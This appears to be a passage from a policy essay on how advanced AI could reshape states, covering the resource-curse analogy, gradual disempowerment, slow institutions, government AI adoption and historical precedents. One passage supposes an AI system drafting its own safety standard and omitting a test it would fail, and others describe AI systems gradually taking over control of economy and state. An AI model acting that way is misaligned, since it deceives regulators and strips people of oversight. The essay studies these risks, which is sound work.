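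*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. One cause is that a government with oil money has little financial reason to invest in its people. AI could have the same effect. In a hypothetical example, a school place costs 10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 60,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back 18,000, a profit of 8,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 15,000, the government gets back 4,500 and loses 5,500, so a government interested only in revenue would close the school.

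Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff the army and the ministries. AI could do that work too. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. A sharp rise in the share from AI companies would be an early warning.

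The two accounts differ on who would end up with power. Drago and Laine mostly fear a small group of people who own or control AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that even this group could gradually lose control to AI systems that run the economy and the state for purposes nobody chose. Carvalho (2025) is closer to Drago and Laine. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, he describes elites who no longer depend on workers, undo the social reforms of the twentieth century and withdraw into their own households. But he presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention.

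Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money, could deepen people's dependence on the state. Workers who come to live on government payments lose some of the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the government gains leverage over them. They conclude that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, which has to stay responsive to citizens while it is losing its reasons to do so.

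### Votes, laws and property

States support people for political as well as economic reasons. Drago and Laine themselves note that people can affect whether rulers stay in power. Retired people earn little from work, but democracies still pay their pensions and treat their illnesses because retirees vote, the law entitles them to the money, and younger people expect to need the same help. A population without jobs could protect itself in the same ways, at least while elections remained fair.

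The evidence from resource-rich states is also mixed. Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is a rich democracy, while nearly three quarters of Congo's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Outcomes also differ among autocracies. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, just over $8,000 a year. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

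Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on these two countries, who argue that rulers of oil states spend according to the threats they see to their survival. If that is right, AI's effect on police and armies may matter more than its effect on tax revenue. A ruler who gets all his money from AI companies still has a reason to build clinics if he fears a revolt. If his machines can prevent any revolt, he would need another reason, such as having to win an election or simply wanting to build them.

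Law can deliberately preserve some of the state's dependence on people. A constitution could require human judges, or human officers in command of armed units, even where machines would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that states that accept such handicaps lose out to competitors, especially in defence. This objection is serious for armies but weaker for courts, because keeping human judges doesn't weaken a country's defence.

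Income from ownership could also outlast wages. If citizens held shares in AI companies through pension funds, they would have income that did not come from the government, which could withhold it only by seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might become richer this way while their share of economic power still shrank. The protection also depends on who owns the shares, since someone with no savings when they lose their job to AI gains nothing from a rule that protects investors.

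AI may also strengthen citizens. Bullock and colleagues expect personal AI agents to make it easier to gather information, negotiate and organize. They also recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an agency learn one fact, such as whether a person is over 18, without seeing the rest of the record. They cite Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, as a public system that already works at scale. Its algorithm gives more weight to notes that people from different political sides support, and anyone can inspect the code.

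In the corridor model, a technology that adds equally to the power of the state and society does no harm, because only the gap between them matters. But citizens' tools may depend on the same few suppliers. Carvalho warns that a dominant AI company could deny firms or whole countries access to applications they rely on. A protest movement whose organizing software runs on one company's servers depends on that company's willingness to keep serving it.

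### Conditions that favour each equilibrium

A move towards despotism is most likely where the state is already stronger than society, because the shock then widens an existing gap. The state gains an advantage if its agencies can pool their data, if a few companies pay most of the taxes and depend on government contracts, and if machines replace soldiers and police before courts or legislatures have set limits. Rivalry with other countries also strengthens the state, much as war did in Prussia.

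The absent Leviathan becomes more likely if powerful AI spreads widely while government is slow to adopt it, as in the adoption gap that Vaintrob describes. It also becomes more likely if private substitutes are good enough for the rich to stop caring about public services. People who buy their own security, schooling and arbitration have less reason to vote for the taxes that pay for everyone else's. States that can barely collect taxes now are closest to this outcome.

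Some outcomes fit neither side of the corridor. Carvalho expects the largest AI companies to merge gradually with the security services, so that citizens face a very strong but only partly public partnership. The model does not account for a company that is stronger than most citizens and not fully under the state's control. In such a country, elections might still decide who runs the government but not who runs the AI.

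A third possibility is a new balance in which state and society are both much stronger than today. Both would have to gain strength at a similar pace. Citizens would need AI that neither the government nor a single supplier can switch off, and legislatures would have to rewrite laws that are bearable only because nobody fully enforces them. The government would need enough capacity to regulate AI companies without relying on their advice.

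## Can institutions change fast enough?

The plausibility of each of the four paths depends partly on how much time governments will have. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that governments may have very little, because AI could produce a century of technological progress in about a decade while the people governing the results would still think, meet and vote at about the same speed as now.

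### A century of progress in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability also falls about tenfold each year. Together, these two AI trends could increase AI research labour 25-fold each year. This growth adds little to total research while AI does only a small part of it. But if people and AI each contributed one unit of research in some year, the total would rise from 2 units to about 26 a year later.

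Progress grows more slowly than effort, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, where companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

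Research also needs laboratories, machines and drug trials, and more thinking doesn't make a trial finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science need few experiments, and that AI could design much better experiments for other fields. To be cautious, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, and growth in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times that. They assume the size of this correction rather than measuring it. A field that depends on ten-year trials might not speed up much however many AI researchers joined it.

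Many employees of AI companies now take the prospect of rapid technological change seriously. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about uneven acceleration, since if everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The problem would be the same if technology advanced at its usual speed but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

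Fixed schedules cause a similar difficulty. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms. If technology changed ten times faster, each term would span twenty years' worth of change at the earlier pace. AI advisers could help members understand the changes, but couldn't make the next election happen sooner.

### The railroad case at ten times the speed

American railroad regulation, for example, took 37 years to get from the first state commission to clear federal power over rates. The table shows how long each step took, how long it would have to take to keep up if technology changed ten times as fast, and how much technological change would occur at that pace if the step took as long as before.

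| Step | Actual time | Time at a tenfold pace | Technological change if the step is no faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state commission to first federal one (1869–1887) | 18 years | 22 months | 180 years' worth |
| Federal commission to its defeat in court (1887–1897) | 10 years | 12 months | 100 years' worth |
| Defeat to repair by Congress (1897–1906) | 9 years | 11 months | 90 years' worth |
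| Total | 37 years | 3.7 years | 370 years' worth |

Voters elected a new House eighteen times during the original 37 years. In 3.7 years they would elect one only once or twice, so a party that lost the argument over railroads would have little chance to win it at the next election.

AI could speed up some of the work of government. Suppose that gathering evidence and drafting took three of the nine years before the 1906 repair, and that elections, bargaining and persuading people took the other six. (This division is invented.) If AI made the first part ten times faster, the repair would take 6.3 years. Even if the first part were instant, the repair would still take six years, and the tenfold pace allows only 11 months. A government that wants to move much faster therefore has to shorten the political part, which is also when opponents get a hearing.

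The calculation also assumes that new technology causes problems as soon as it is invented. Railroad commissions dealt with tracks and freight rates, which appeared long after the steam engine. If AI advanced ten times faster but its use spread only twice as fast, lawmakers would have 18.5 years instead of 3.7. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is a reason to expect something closer to 18.5 years for hospitals and offices, though not for cyberattacks.

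Railroad regulation could have taken less than 37 years, because much of the delay came from farmers and railroads fighting over money. Later lawmakers could copy the solution without repeating the fight. The first New Deal agencies took two years to create, but the law on how to oversee them did not pass until 1946. This suggests that a government can create new powers much faster than it can agree on how to check them.

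The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. If technology were changing ten times as fast, more than thirty years' worth of change at the current pace would have taken place between the first draft and the final vote. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also expects the law to be difficult to amend.

### How fast governments are adopting AI

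Governments have been quicker to start using AI than to legislate on it, at least on paper. US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, the total rose from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of these (1,818), and the rest were still plans or had some other status.

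The inventory also misses a good deal. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products without listing each one, so an official who drafts letters with an ordinary AI assistant may add nothing to the count. The inventory also counts a chatbot for ten employees the same as a system that screens a million claims.

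Adoption is also very uneven. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that five of the 41 reporting agencies, led by the Department of Health and Human Services, account for more than half of the uses (1,893). The news site GovExec (2026) reports that agencies mostly use AI to summarize text, find patterns in data, make predictions and run chatbots.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, which obliges them to test the system, review it independently, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial reading of the data, finds that for each required safeguard, about seven in ten agencies reported nothing. An outsider can't tell from a blank entry whether the safeguard is in place.

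In April 2026 agencies had to bring certain high-impact systems up to minimum standards or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around then, and that some removed the high-impact label from systems. Some of those systems may never have deserved the label. But if an agency can meet a deadline by reclassifying a system, the deadline may speed up the paperwork more than the testing.

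The United Arab Emirates has a much more ambitious plan. In April 2026 its government announced it would move half of its sectors, services and processes to agentic AI within two years. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported in November that the government had chosen its first 17 technology partners. The government also intends to train 80,000 employees, halve the time government operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90 percent.

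All of these figures except the number of partners are targets. They are also hard to check, because the result depends on what the government counts. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, and the ten largest handle 90 percent of all applications. If it moves 50 of the smaller services to AI agents, it has transformed half of its services, but these handle only about 6 percent of applications. The quality target is even harder to check, because an independent evaluator would need to know how many decisions were wrong before the programme began.

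The best evidence from outside the agencies points to slower change. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), a study of how governments respond to surges in demand caused by AI, found 21 cases in which a government introduced its own AI tools. Almost all of these tools handled a single step, such as sorting public comments or spotting forged medical certificates. Faster change is still possible in the Emirates, where no elected parliament can block the cabinet's orders to ministries. But the evidence so far shows only that the government can decide quickly, and a count of completed and correct decisions is needed to show whether it can also deliver quickly.

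### Why agencies adopt slowly, or badly

Vaintrob attributes the adoption gap partly to weak incentives. In *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026) formally model the incentives of two people, an agency director and a political overseer such as a minister. The director wants a bigger agency and good results but fears scandal. The overseer wants better services at low cost and worries about unions, civil liberties groups and visible job losses. The overseer first decides how much AI to permit and how many jobs to protect, and the director then works within those limits.

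The overseer allows the first bit of AI only if

$$\beta Q_A-\gamma C_A > R'(0)+L'(0)$$

Here $Q_A$ is the improvement in service from a little AI and $C_A$ is its cost. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much the overseer cares about each. $R'(0)$ is the opposition the first step would provoke, and $L'(0)$ is the political damage from the staffing changes that come with it.

Suppose a minister values the improvement from a new system at 10 and its expense at 4, expects opposition worth 3, and puts the political damage from staffing changes at 1. The net benefit is 6, which exceeds the combined 4 for opposition and staffing, so she approves the system. Shortly before an election, headlines about lost jobs would hurt her more, and the damage from staffing changes rises to 4. Opposition and staffing now total 7, so she refuses the same system. If the technology improves until the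 benefit is worth 12, the net benefit rises to 8 and she approves the system even shortly before the election.

So AI can improve for years without affecting an agency and then suddenly cross the threshold. The agency would then be starting late and with little experience, and Vaintrob fears that agencies in this position will rush adoption.

The director's motives can make adoption bad as well as slow, because they need not depend on whether claimants get the right answer. If the people who set budgets look only at the number of employees, a system that replaces clerks makes the agency look smaller, so the director has a reason to resist it. If they treat AI spending as a sign of a modern agency, the director gains from buying a system even when it does little for the public.

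Job protection slows adoption in the model because an agency that can't reduce its routine staff saves less by buying AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig think this can be useful while AI is unreliable, since the protected employees are there to catch errors and handle exceptions.

Their evidence for the model is indirect. They matched employment records from US federal agencies between 2019 and 2024 with scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI. Where a workforce shifted towards more exposed occupations, the share of routine jobs fell and the share of expert jobs rose, each by about 1.5 percentage points for a typical quarterly shift. But each occupation's score stays fixed, so an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of jobs changes. An agency that never bought any AI could show the same pattern, so the results can't show that AI caused these changes.

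The data also end before the staff cuts of 2025 and 2026, which removed much of the job protection in the model. The cuts should speed up adoption, but they also remove people who could check the results. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (October 2026) reported that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture no longer considered it workable to keep a person involved in AI decisions. An agency in this position could end up with full automation without anyone having judged the system ready.

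### When citizens adopt AI first

An agency that postpones adopting AI still has to deal with people who use it. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI increases the number or complexity of requests enough to seriously strain a public service. Their definition covers ordinary chatbots that can search the web as well as more independent agents. Some German social courts, for example, attribute much of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI, and some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

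To find cases, Schmitz and colleagues had a language model with web access search 13 areas of government in 12 countries. It named 2,288 services that might be affected. A case entered the dataset only if it passed three tests:

- There was a specific and plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
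- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

After further automated research and a human check of every case, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. In 87 percent of the 84 cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text and then submitted it themselves, so most of this flooding required only a chatbot.

The dataset can't show how common flooding is, because it contains only cases that someone noticed and blamed on AI. Just 25 of the cases include figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. But officials can easily miss AI use in a short online form, where a request looks the same whether a person or AI filled it in, so the true number could also be higher.

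The most exposed services offer a lot of money and used to put people off by being complicated. Court claims and tax returns are the main examples. Their complexity rationed them, though nobody designed it to, and governments often budget on the assumption that many eligible people will never apply. A service that accepts one short, structured form per person each year is much less exposed.

Fees are one of the quickest responses because they need little more than a payment system, and some places can introduce them without a new law. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. In an invented example, a successful claim is worth $300, and preparing one used to take $200 worth of effort. Someone with an even chance of winning would get $150 on average, so they didn't file. AI cuts the effort to $10, so they now file. A $150 fee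 raises the total cost to $160, which stops the claim again.

But the fee also changes who can claim. A well-off applicant with a 60 percent chance of winning expects $180 and files. A poor applicant with a 90 percent chance expects $270, but can't file if she doesn't have $150 to spare this month. The old paperwork was also unfair, because it favoured people with education or a lawyer. AI removed some of that unfairness, and the fee replaces it with another kind. The fee also doesn't discourage long letters, because sending 4,000 pages costs the same as sending one.

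Other barriers can be put up just as quickly. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked certain internet addresses from submitting comments on energy policy. Better responses take longer because they require investment, cooperation between agencies and often new legislation. Structured forms and secure digital identities, for instance, would let an agency limit each person to a fair number of requests and process simple ones automatically. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments to avoid collapse but make services harder to use. They recommend identifying the exposed services now, because a redesign that takes years won't help once the surge has begun.

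### Slowing the technology instead

If institutions can't change fast enough, AI developers could slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued in September 2026 for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he said that, as a first step, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

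The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that a six-week delay in Anthropic's training gains very little time. Using the group's model, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, and thinks this slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company will use them when training resumes.

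Restricting how companies use their new models would gain more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model, but researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

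These estimates come from one model of an uncertain process, and Lifland stresses that the possible results vary widely. He also favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so he has no reason to exaggerate the benefits of a short one. But whatever the exact number of days, any company that keeps doing research while one training run waits will lose less time than the length of the wait.

How useful a short delay is depends on what it is used for. Six weeks may be enough to improve one company's computer security, but four months is only about a ninth of the time the European Union needed for the AI Act. International rules can take far longer. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts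 now have two years to draft a text, and governments still haven't decided whether it will be binding.

The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would give governments about fourteen years, only slightly longer than they took to agree to begin drafting rules on weapons. More time might not have helped the weapons talks much, because the United States wanted a nonbinding agreement and Russia resisted binding rules, and neither position was due to a lack of time.

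A long slowdown also requires a kind of institution that does not exist. A company can decide on its own to wait six weeks, but if it waits for years its competitors will overtake it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees signed, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Governments need the extra time because they are slow, but to get it they would have to negotiate and verify that agreement quickly.

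Letting the companies organize a slowdown themselves would avoid some of this difficulty, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that an industry shouldn't police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Amodei also wants legislation, including a government power to block dangerous models. Such a law would meet part of Karpf's objection, but only once a legislature had passed it.

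### Which institutions can change quickly

Institutions change fastest when one person or small group already has the legal power to act. An agency head can impose a permitted fee within weeks, and the Emirati cabinet can set a target for every ministry in one meeting. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, a newsletter post, says the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. If so, the executive branch took only days to impose a stronger restriction on AI than any legislature had imposed in years.

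Legislatures can be quick when an emergency weakens the opposition, as in 1933. Courts are slower because they have to wait for someone to bring a case. International bodies that need the consent of every major power are the slowest because any government that benefits from delay can cause it.

The pressure to change also has to reach someone who can act on it. A backlog of 50,000 requests burdens the agency itself, so the agency responds. An AI system that wrongly refuses claims mainly harms the claimants. Institutions are therefore likely to protect themselves from overload sooner than they correct the harm they do to others. Money and rivalry reinforce this tendency because they reward governments for automating but not directly for hearing appeals.

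If AI progress accelerates greatly, these differences in speed could shift power towards presidents, cabinets and companies even if nobody intended it. Legislatures and courts would act only after the important choices had been made and become hard to reverse. A legislature can reduce this disadvantage by deciding some things in advance. It could give an agency emergency powers that expire after six months unless members vote to renew them, or adopt Caputo's rule for reviewing major updates to AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise recommend starting to design new institutions before the acceleration begins. But a legislature that acts this early faces the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma.

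## How far the historical analogies hold

Comparing AI with the railroads, or with the larger historical changes that forecasters cite, is useful only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Bullock and colleagues argue that printing and the industrial revolution forced societies to restructure government, and that AI will probably require something similar. Historians of Britain have studied another case, the inspectors who began visiting factories and emigrant ships in the 1830s.

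| Technology | Change in government | Proposed cause | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Centralized states with constitutional limits | Easier record-keeping and a growing merchant class | About 240 years (1450–1688) |
| Factory machinery and mass emigration by ship | Expert inspectorates | Scandals, and what inspectors learned on the job | About 50 years (1803–1855) |
| Industrialization | Wide suffrage and the welfare state | Workers' ability to threaten a revolt | About 80 years (1832–1914) |

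### Printing and the early modern state

According to Bullock and colleagues, printing helped governments keep records, merchants wanted a state that would enforce contracts and property rights, and government became more centralized. After Europe's wars of religion, these stronger states came under constitutional limits, as England did in 1688.

For the first step they cite Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), but that paper measures the growth of cities instead. Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had opened presses in 205 cities, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. The cities with presses had grown no faster than similar cities before then, but from 1500 to 1600 they grew at least 20 percentage points more.

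Printers might have picked cities that were about to grow, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing. At first only a few men in Mainz knew the technique, and they carried it outwards, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press whatever their prospects. Using this method, Dittmar estimates the advantage at 78 points. He found no such effect for distance from Paris, London or Venice. He can't rule out that the higher figure partly reflects cities near Mainz having more to gain from printing.

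The study is good evidence that printing helped commerce. Presses printed hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and bookkeeping manuals for merchants, and ports with presses gained the most. But the study doesn't test whether printing strengthened the state, and its count of cities with presses fits that idea badly. Italy had 56 such cities and Germany had 40, the two highest totals in Europe, yet both stayed divided into many small states until the nineteenth century. England had only three. The number of cities is a crude measure of printing, since London's printers could supply much of the country, but presses alone did not determine what kind of state a country got.

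The religious wars are a bigger problem for anyone who finds this precedent reassuring. Martin Luther began his protest against the Catholic Church in 1517, and printed pamphlets spread it. Religious conflict continued on and off until the Thirty Years War ended in 1648. During that war, parts of northeastern Germany lost up to 30 percent of their people, and the output of German presses fell by about 80 percent. In the Netherlands, another battleground, cities with presses grew more slowly than those without. Dittmar argues that the wars were partly a result of printing, which had helped to spread the religious dispute.

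War may also explain better than printing why states grew stronger. Rulers who had to pay for large armies needed tax collectors and records whether or not their subjects read books. Either way, 130 years of religious conflict passed between Luther's first pamphlets and the Peace of Westphalia.

### Inspectors, scandals and ideas

The historian Oliver MacDonagh thought that government could grow without anyone planning it. MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, proposed a sequence that he had worked out largely from laws on emigrant ships:

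1. A scandal exposes something that the public finds intolerable, such as passengers dying of fever in overcrowded ships, and Parliament forbids it. The first such law dates from 1803.
2. The law achieves little because nobody enforces it, so the government appoints inspectors. Emigration officers and factory inspectors both date from 1833.
3. The inspectors discover gaps in the law, and ask for stronger powers and a central office to direct them.
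4. They learn that no single law will end the abuse, and come to treat regulation as permanent work that depends on collecting evidence.
5. They gain the discretion to settle detailed rules themselves, as the emigration service did in the 1850s.

Inspectors were new to English law, which mostly punished people after the harm was done. MacDonagh quotes a legal scholar comparing the common law to a God who "waits for you to commit the sin and then pounces".

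If MacDonagh was right, a weak first law on AI would be less worrying than it looks. Nobody would need a good plan at the start, because officials would learn from the law's failure what to ask for next.

MacDonagh's critics replied that he had left out ideas. The jurist A. V. Dicey had earlier popularized the view that much of the credit for Victorian reform belonged to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged laws by how much happiness they produced. According to Roberts, in *Jeremy Bentham and the Victorian Administrative State*, MacDonagh thought Bentham's doctrine in many ways obstructed modern administration. Henry Parris (1960), in a reply also titled *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, found it strange that MacDonagh ignored the unconscious influence of ideas. An official who had never read Bentham might still have absorbed the belief that inspection was the natural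 remedy for an abuse. Jennifer Hart went further in the 1960s, with what Gowan, in *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, calls a "vitriolic attack" on a "Tory school" of historians that included MacDonagh. She thought they played down the people who had fought for reform.

Steam boilers provide a better test than these arguments about influence, because they caused a scandal and the sequence still stalled. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) reports that boiler explosions killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, while accidents killed 244 railway passengers. MacDonagh's prime example of an intolerable evil that led to reform was the danger in textile mills, which Parliament addressed in 1844. By the 1850s, boilers were killing more people than accidents in all the mills under the Factory Acts. A parliamentary committee had investigated steamboat explosions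 as early as 1817, yet bills on boilers failed in the 1860s and 1870s. The law Parliament passed in 1882 provided for investigations after an explosion but did not make inspection beforehand compulsory.

Private alternatives may explain some of the delay. From the 1850s, boiler owners could join an association that inspected boilers or buy insurance that included inspection. Politics probably explains more. Corrigan (1977), in *State Formation and Moral Regulation in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, discusses the historian J. B. Brebner's view that landowners, industrialists and workers each used the state when it suited them and demanded to be left alone when it didn't. On this view, how soon the state acts depends less on the number of deaths than on who would have to pay to prevent them.

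Corrigan adds that new state services often replaced or outlawed organizations that working people had built for themselves. These organizations are easy to forget because the state agencies that survived wrote the reports. Central government's victory was also incomplete. One study that Corrigan cites, on police, public health and poor relief in Lancashire, described the result as "a draw in the match between individualism and State action".

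MacDonagh's sequence therefore describes fairly well what can happen once inspectors exist, but it is much less useful for predicting which dangers will get inspectors.

### The vote and the welfare state

Industrialization brought workers together in factories and cities, where they could organize. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites shared the vote to make their concessions believable to people who might otherwise revolt. In the paper's model, the elite can keep the vote to itself if the threat of revolt recurs often, because people can then expect the concessions to continue.

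Suppose a poor family earns $w$ a year, would receive a further $T$ a year under democracy, and would have $R$ a year after a revolution. Let $q$ be the chance that workers are able to revolt in any given year, and $\delta$ how much people value next year's income relative to this year's. The elite can keep the peace by paying benefits, without sharing the vote, only if

$$w+T-\delta(1-q)T \geq R$$

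The third term is what the family expects to lose because the elite pays benefits only in years when it fears a revolt. In an invented example, $w$ is 10, $T$ is 6, $R$ is 13 and $\delta$ is 0.9. If workers can threaten a revolt in one year out of four, benefits alone are worth about 12 a year to the family. That is less than 13, so the elite has to extend the vote. If they can do so in six years out of ten, benefits are worth nearly 14 and the elite keeps its power. A stronger labour movement can therefore end up with benefits but not the vote.

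Acemoglu and Robinson think Germany's elite redistributed income instead of giving up power. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, and its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced social insurance while a Prussian elite kept control. Men could vote, but parliament couldn't appoint ministers. Britain's labour movement was weaker, and there the vote came first. Earl Grey, who introduced the reform that became law in 1832, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". That law still left some 23 million people without a vote. A second reform, in 1867, followed riots in Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and a third doubled it in 1884. Redistribution came later. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900, and between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions and health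 and unemployment insurance.

Another explanation is that the elite came to think it unjust to deny most people the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the writings of Rousseau and Paine had circulated throughout Europe by the early nineteenth century, so changing values can't easily explain why Germany and Sweden democratized so much later than Britain and France. They accept that values mattered more for women's suffrage, since the women's movement in Britain never seriously threatened a revolution.

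Another explanation is competition between parties. Gertrude Himmelfarb argued in *The Politics of Democracy* (Himmelfarb, 1966) that politicians passed the 1867 act to win the support of the new voters. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a more radical bill than the Liberal one he had just helped to defeat, which fits this explanation. But his act enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strongest, and he lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was unavoidable and fought over its terms. If they are right, unrest led to reform, though party rivalry shaped much of its timing and detail.

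*Workers of the World, Unite!* finds strong support for the theory that governments extend the vote when they fear revolution. It studies European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat at home. The measure is clever because a government can't cause a revolution next door by being slow to reform. But a revolution abroad also spreads ideas, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of fear from that of persuasion. The study also finds some evidence that war led to wider suffrage, which fits Germany and Sweden at the end of the First World War.

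Some cases also don't fit the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* acknowledges that in most countries, some large demonstrations brought no obvious reform. The British Chartists campaigned for the vote through the 1830s and 1840s and didn't get it. Concessions can be reversed, although the model assumes they can't be. France adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the following year.

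### What is different about AI

All three changes depended on technologies that needed people. A state that kept printed records needed clerks to read them, and an industrial state needed workers and soldiers. If AI ends that dependence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the process that extended suffrage may reverse. In the model, a government whose machines could crush any revolt would have no reason to offer either benefits or the vote, because $R$ would fall below $w$. However, citizens of democracies already have the vote, so they start from a better position than people did in 1832.

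MacDonagh's sequence also depends on officials who push for change. The inspectors he describes boarded ships, saw what the law had missed and pressed their superiors to amend the law. AI could collect the same evidence much faster, but the evidence may go unused if no official has seen the problem at first hand or staked a career on solving it.

No earlier technology could draft rules. A printing press could copy a law, but a ministry can ask an AI system to write the safety standard for AI systems. This could shorten the time it takes to fix a failed law. It could also give the system's maker some influence over the standard without any lobbying, for example if the draft left out a test that the system would fail and nobody in the ministry noticed.

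Control of AI is also more concentrated than control of printing was. According to an LSE article on later research, some cities had only one printer, but others had several competing firms, and books were so costly to transport that no printer could dominate Europe. Nagar and Eaves note in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (2026) that the United States and China have over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. They expect countries' institutions to diverge more if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated.

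### Societies that failed to adapt

People usually look for precedents in the histories of countries that still exist and are doing well, which makes adaptation look more likely than it was. Suppose twenty societies face the same shock, ten adapt, and neighbours conquer eight of the ten that don't. A historian who studies only the twelve survivors will find that 83 percent adapted, although only half of the original twenty did.

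The Black Death of the fourteenth century shows how differently societies can respond to the same shock. It killed between 30 and 50 percent of Europe's population, which made labour scarce and raised wages. Nagar and Eaves, following Acemoglu and Robinson, report that lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down and serfdom became harsher, while feudalism weakened in the west. An essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes a similar attempt in the west, an English law of 1351 meant to freeze wages and imprison people who changed jobs. The law failed because the authorities could not enforce it. A government with cheap, reliable surveillance might have succeeded.

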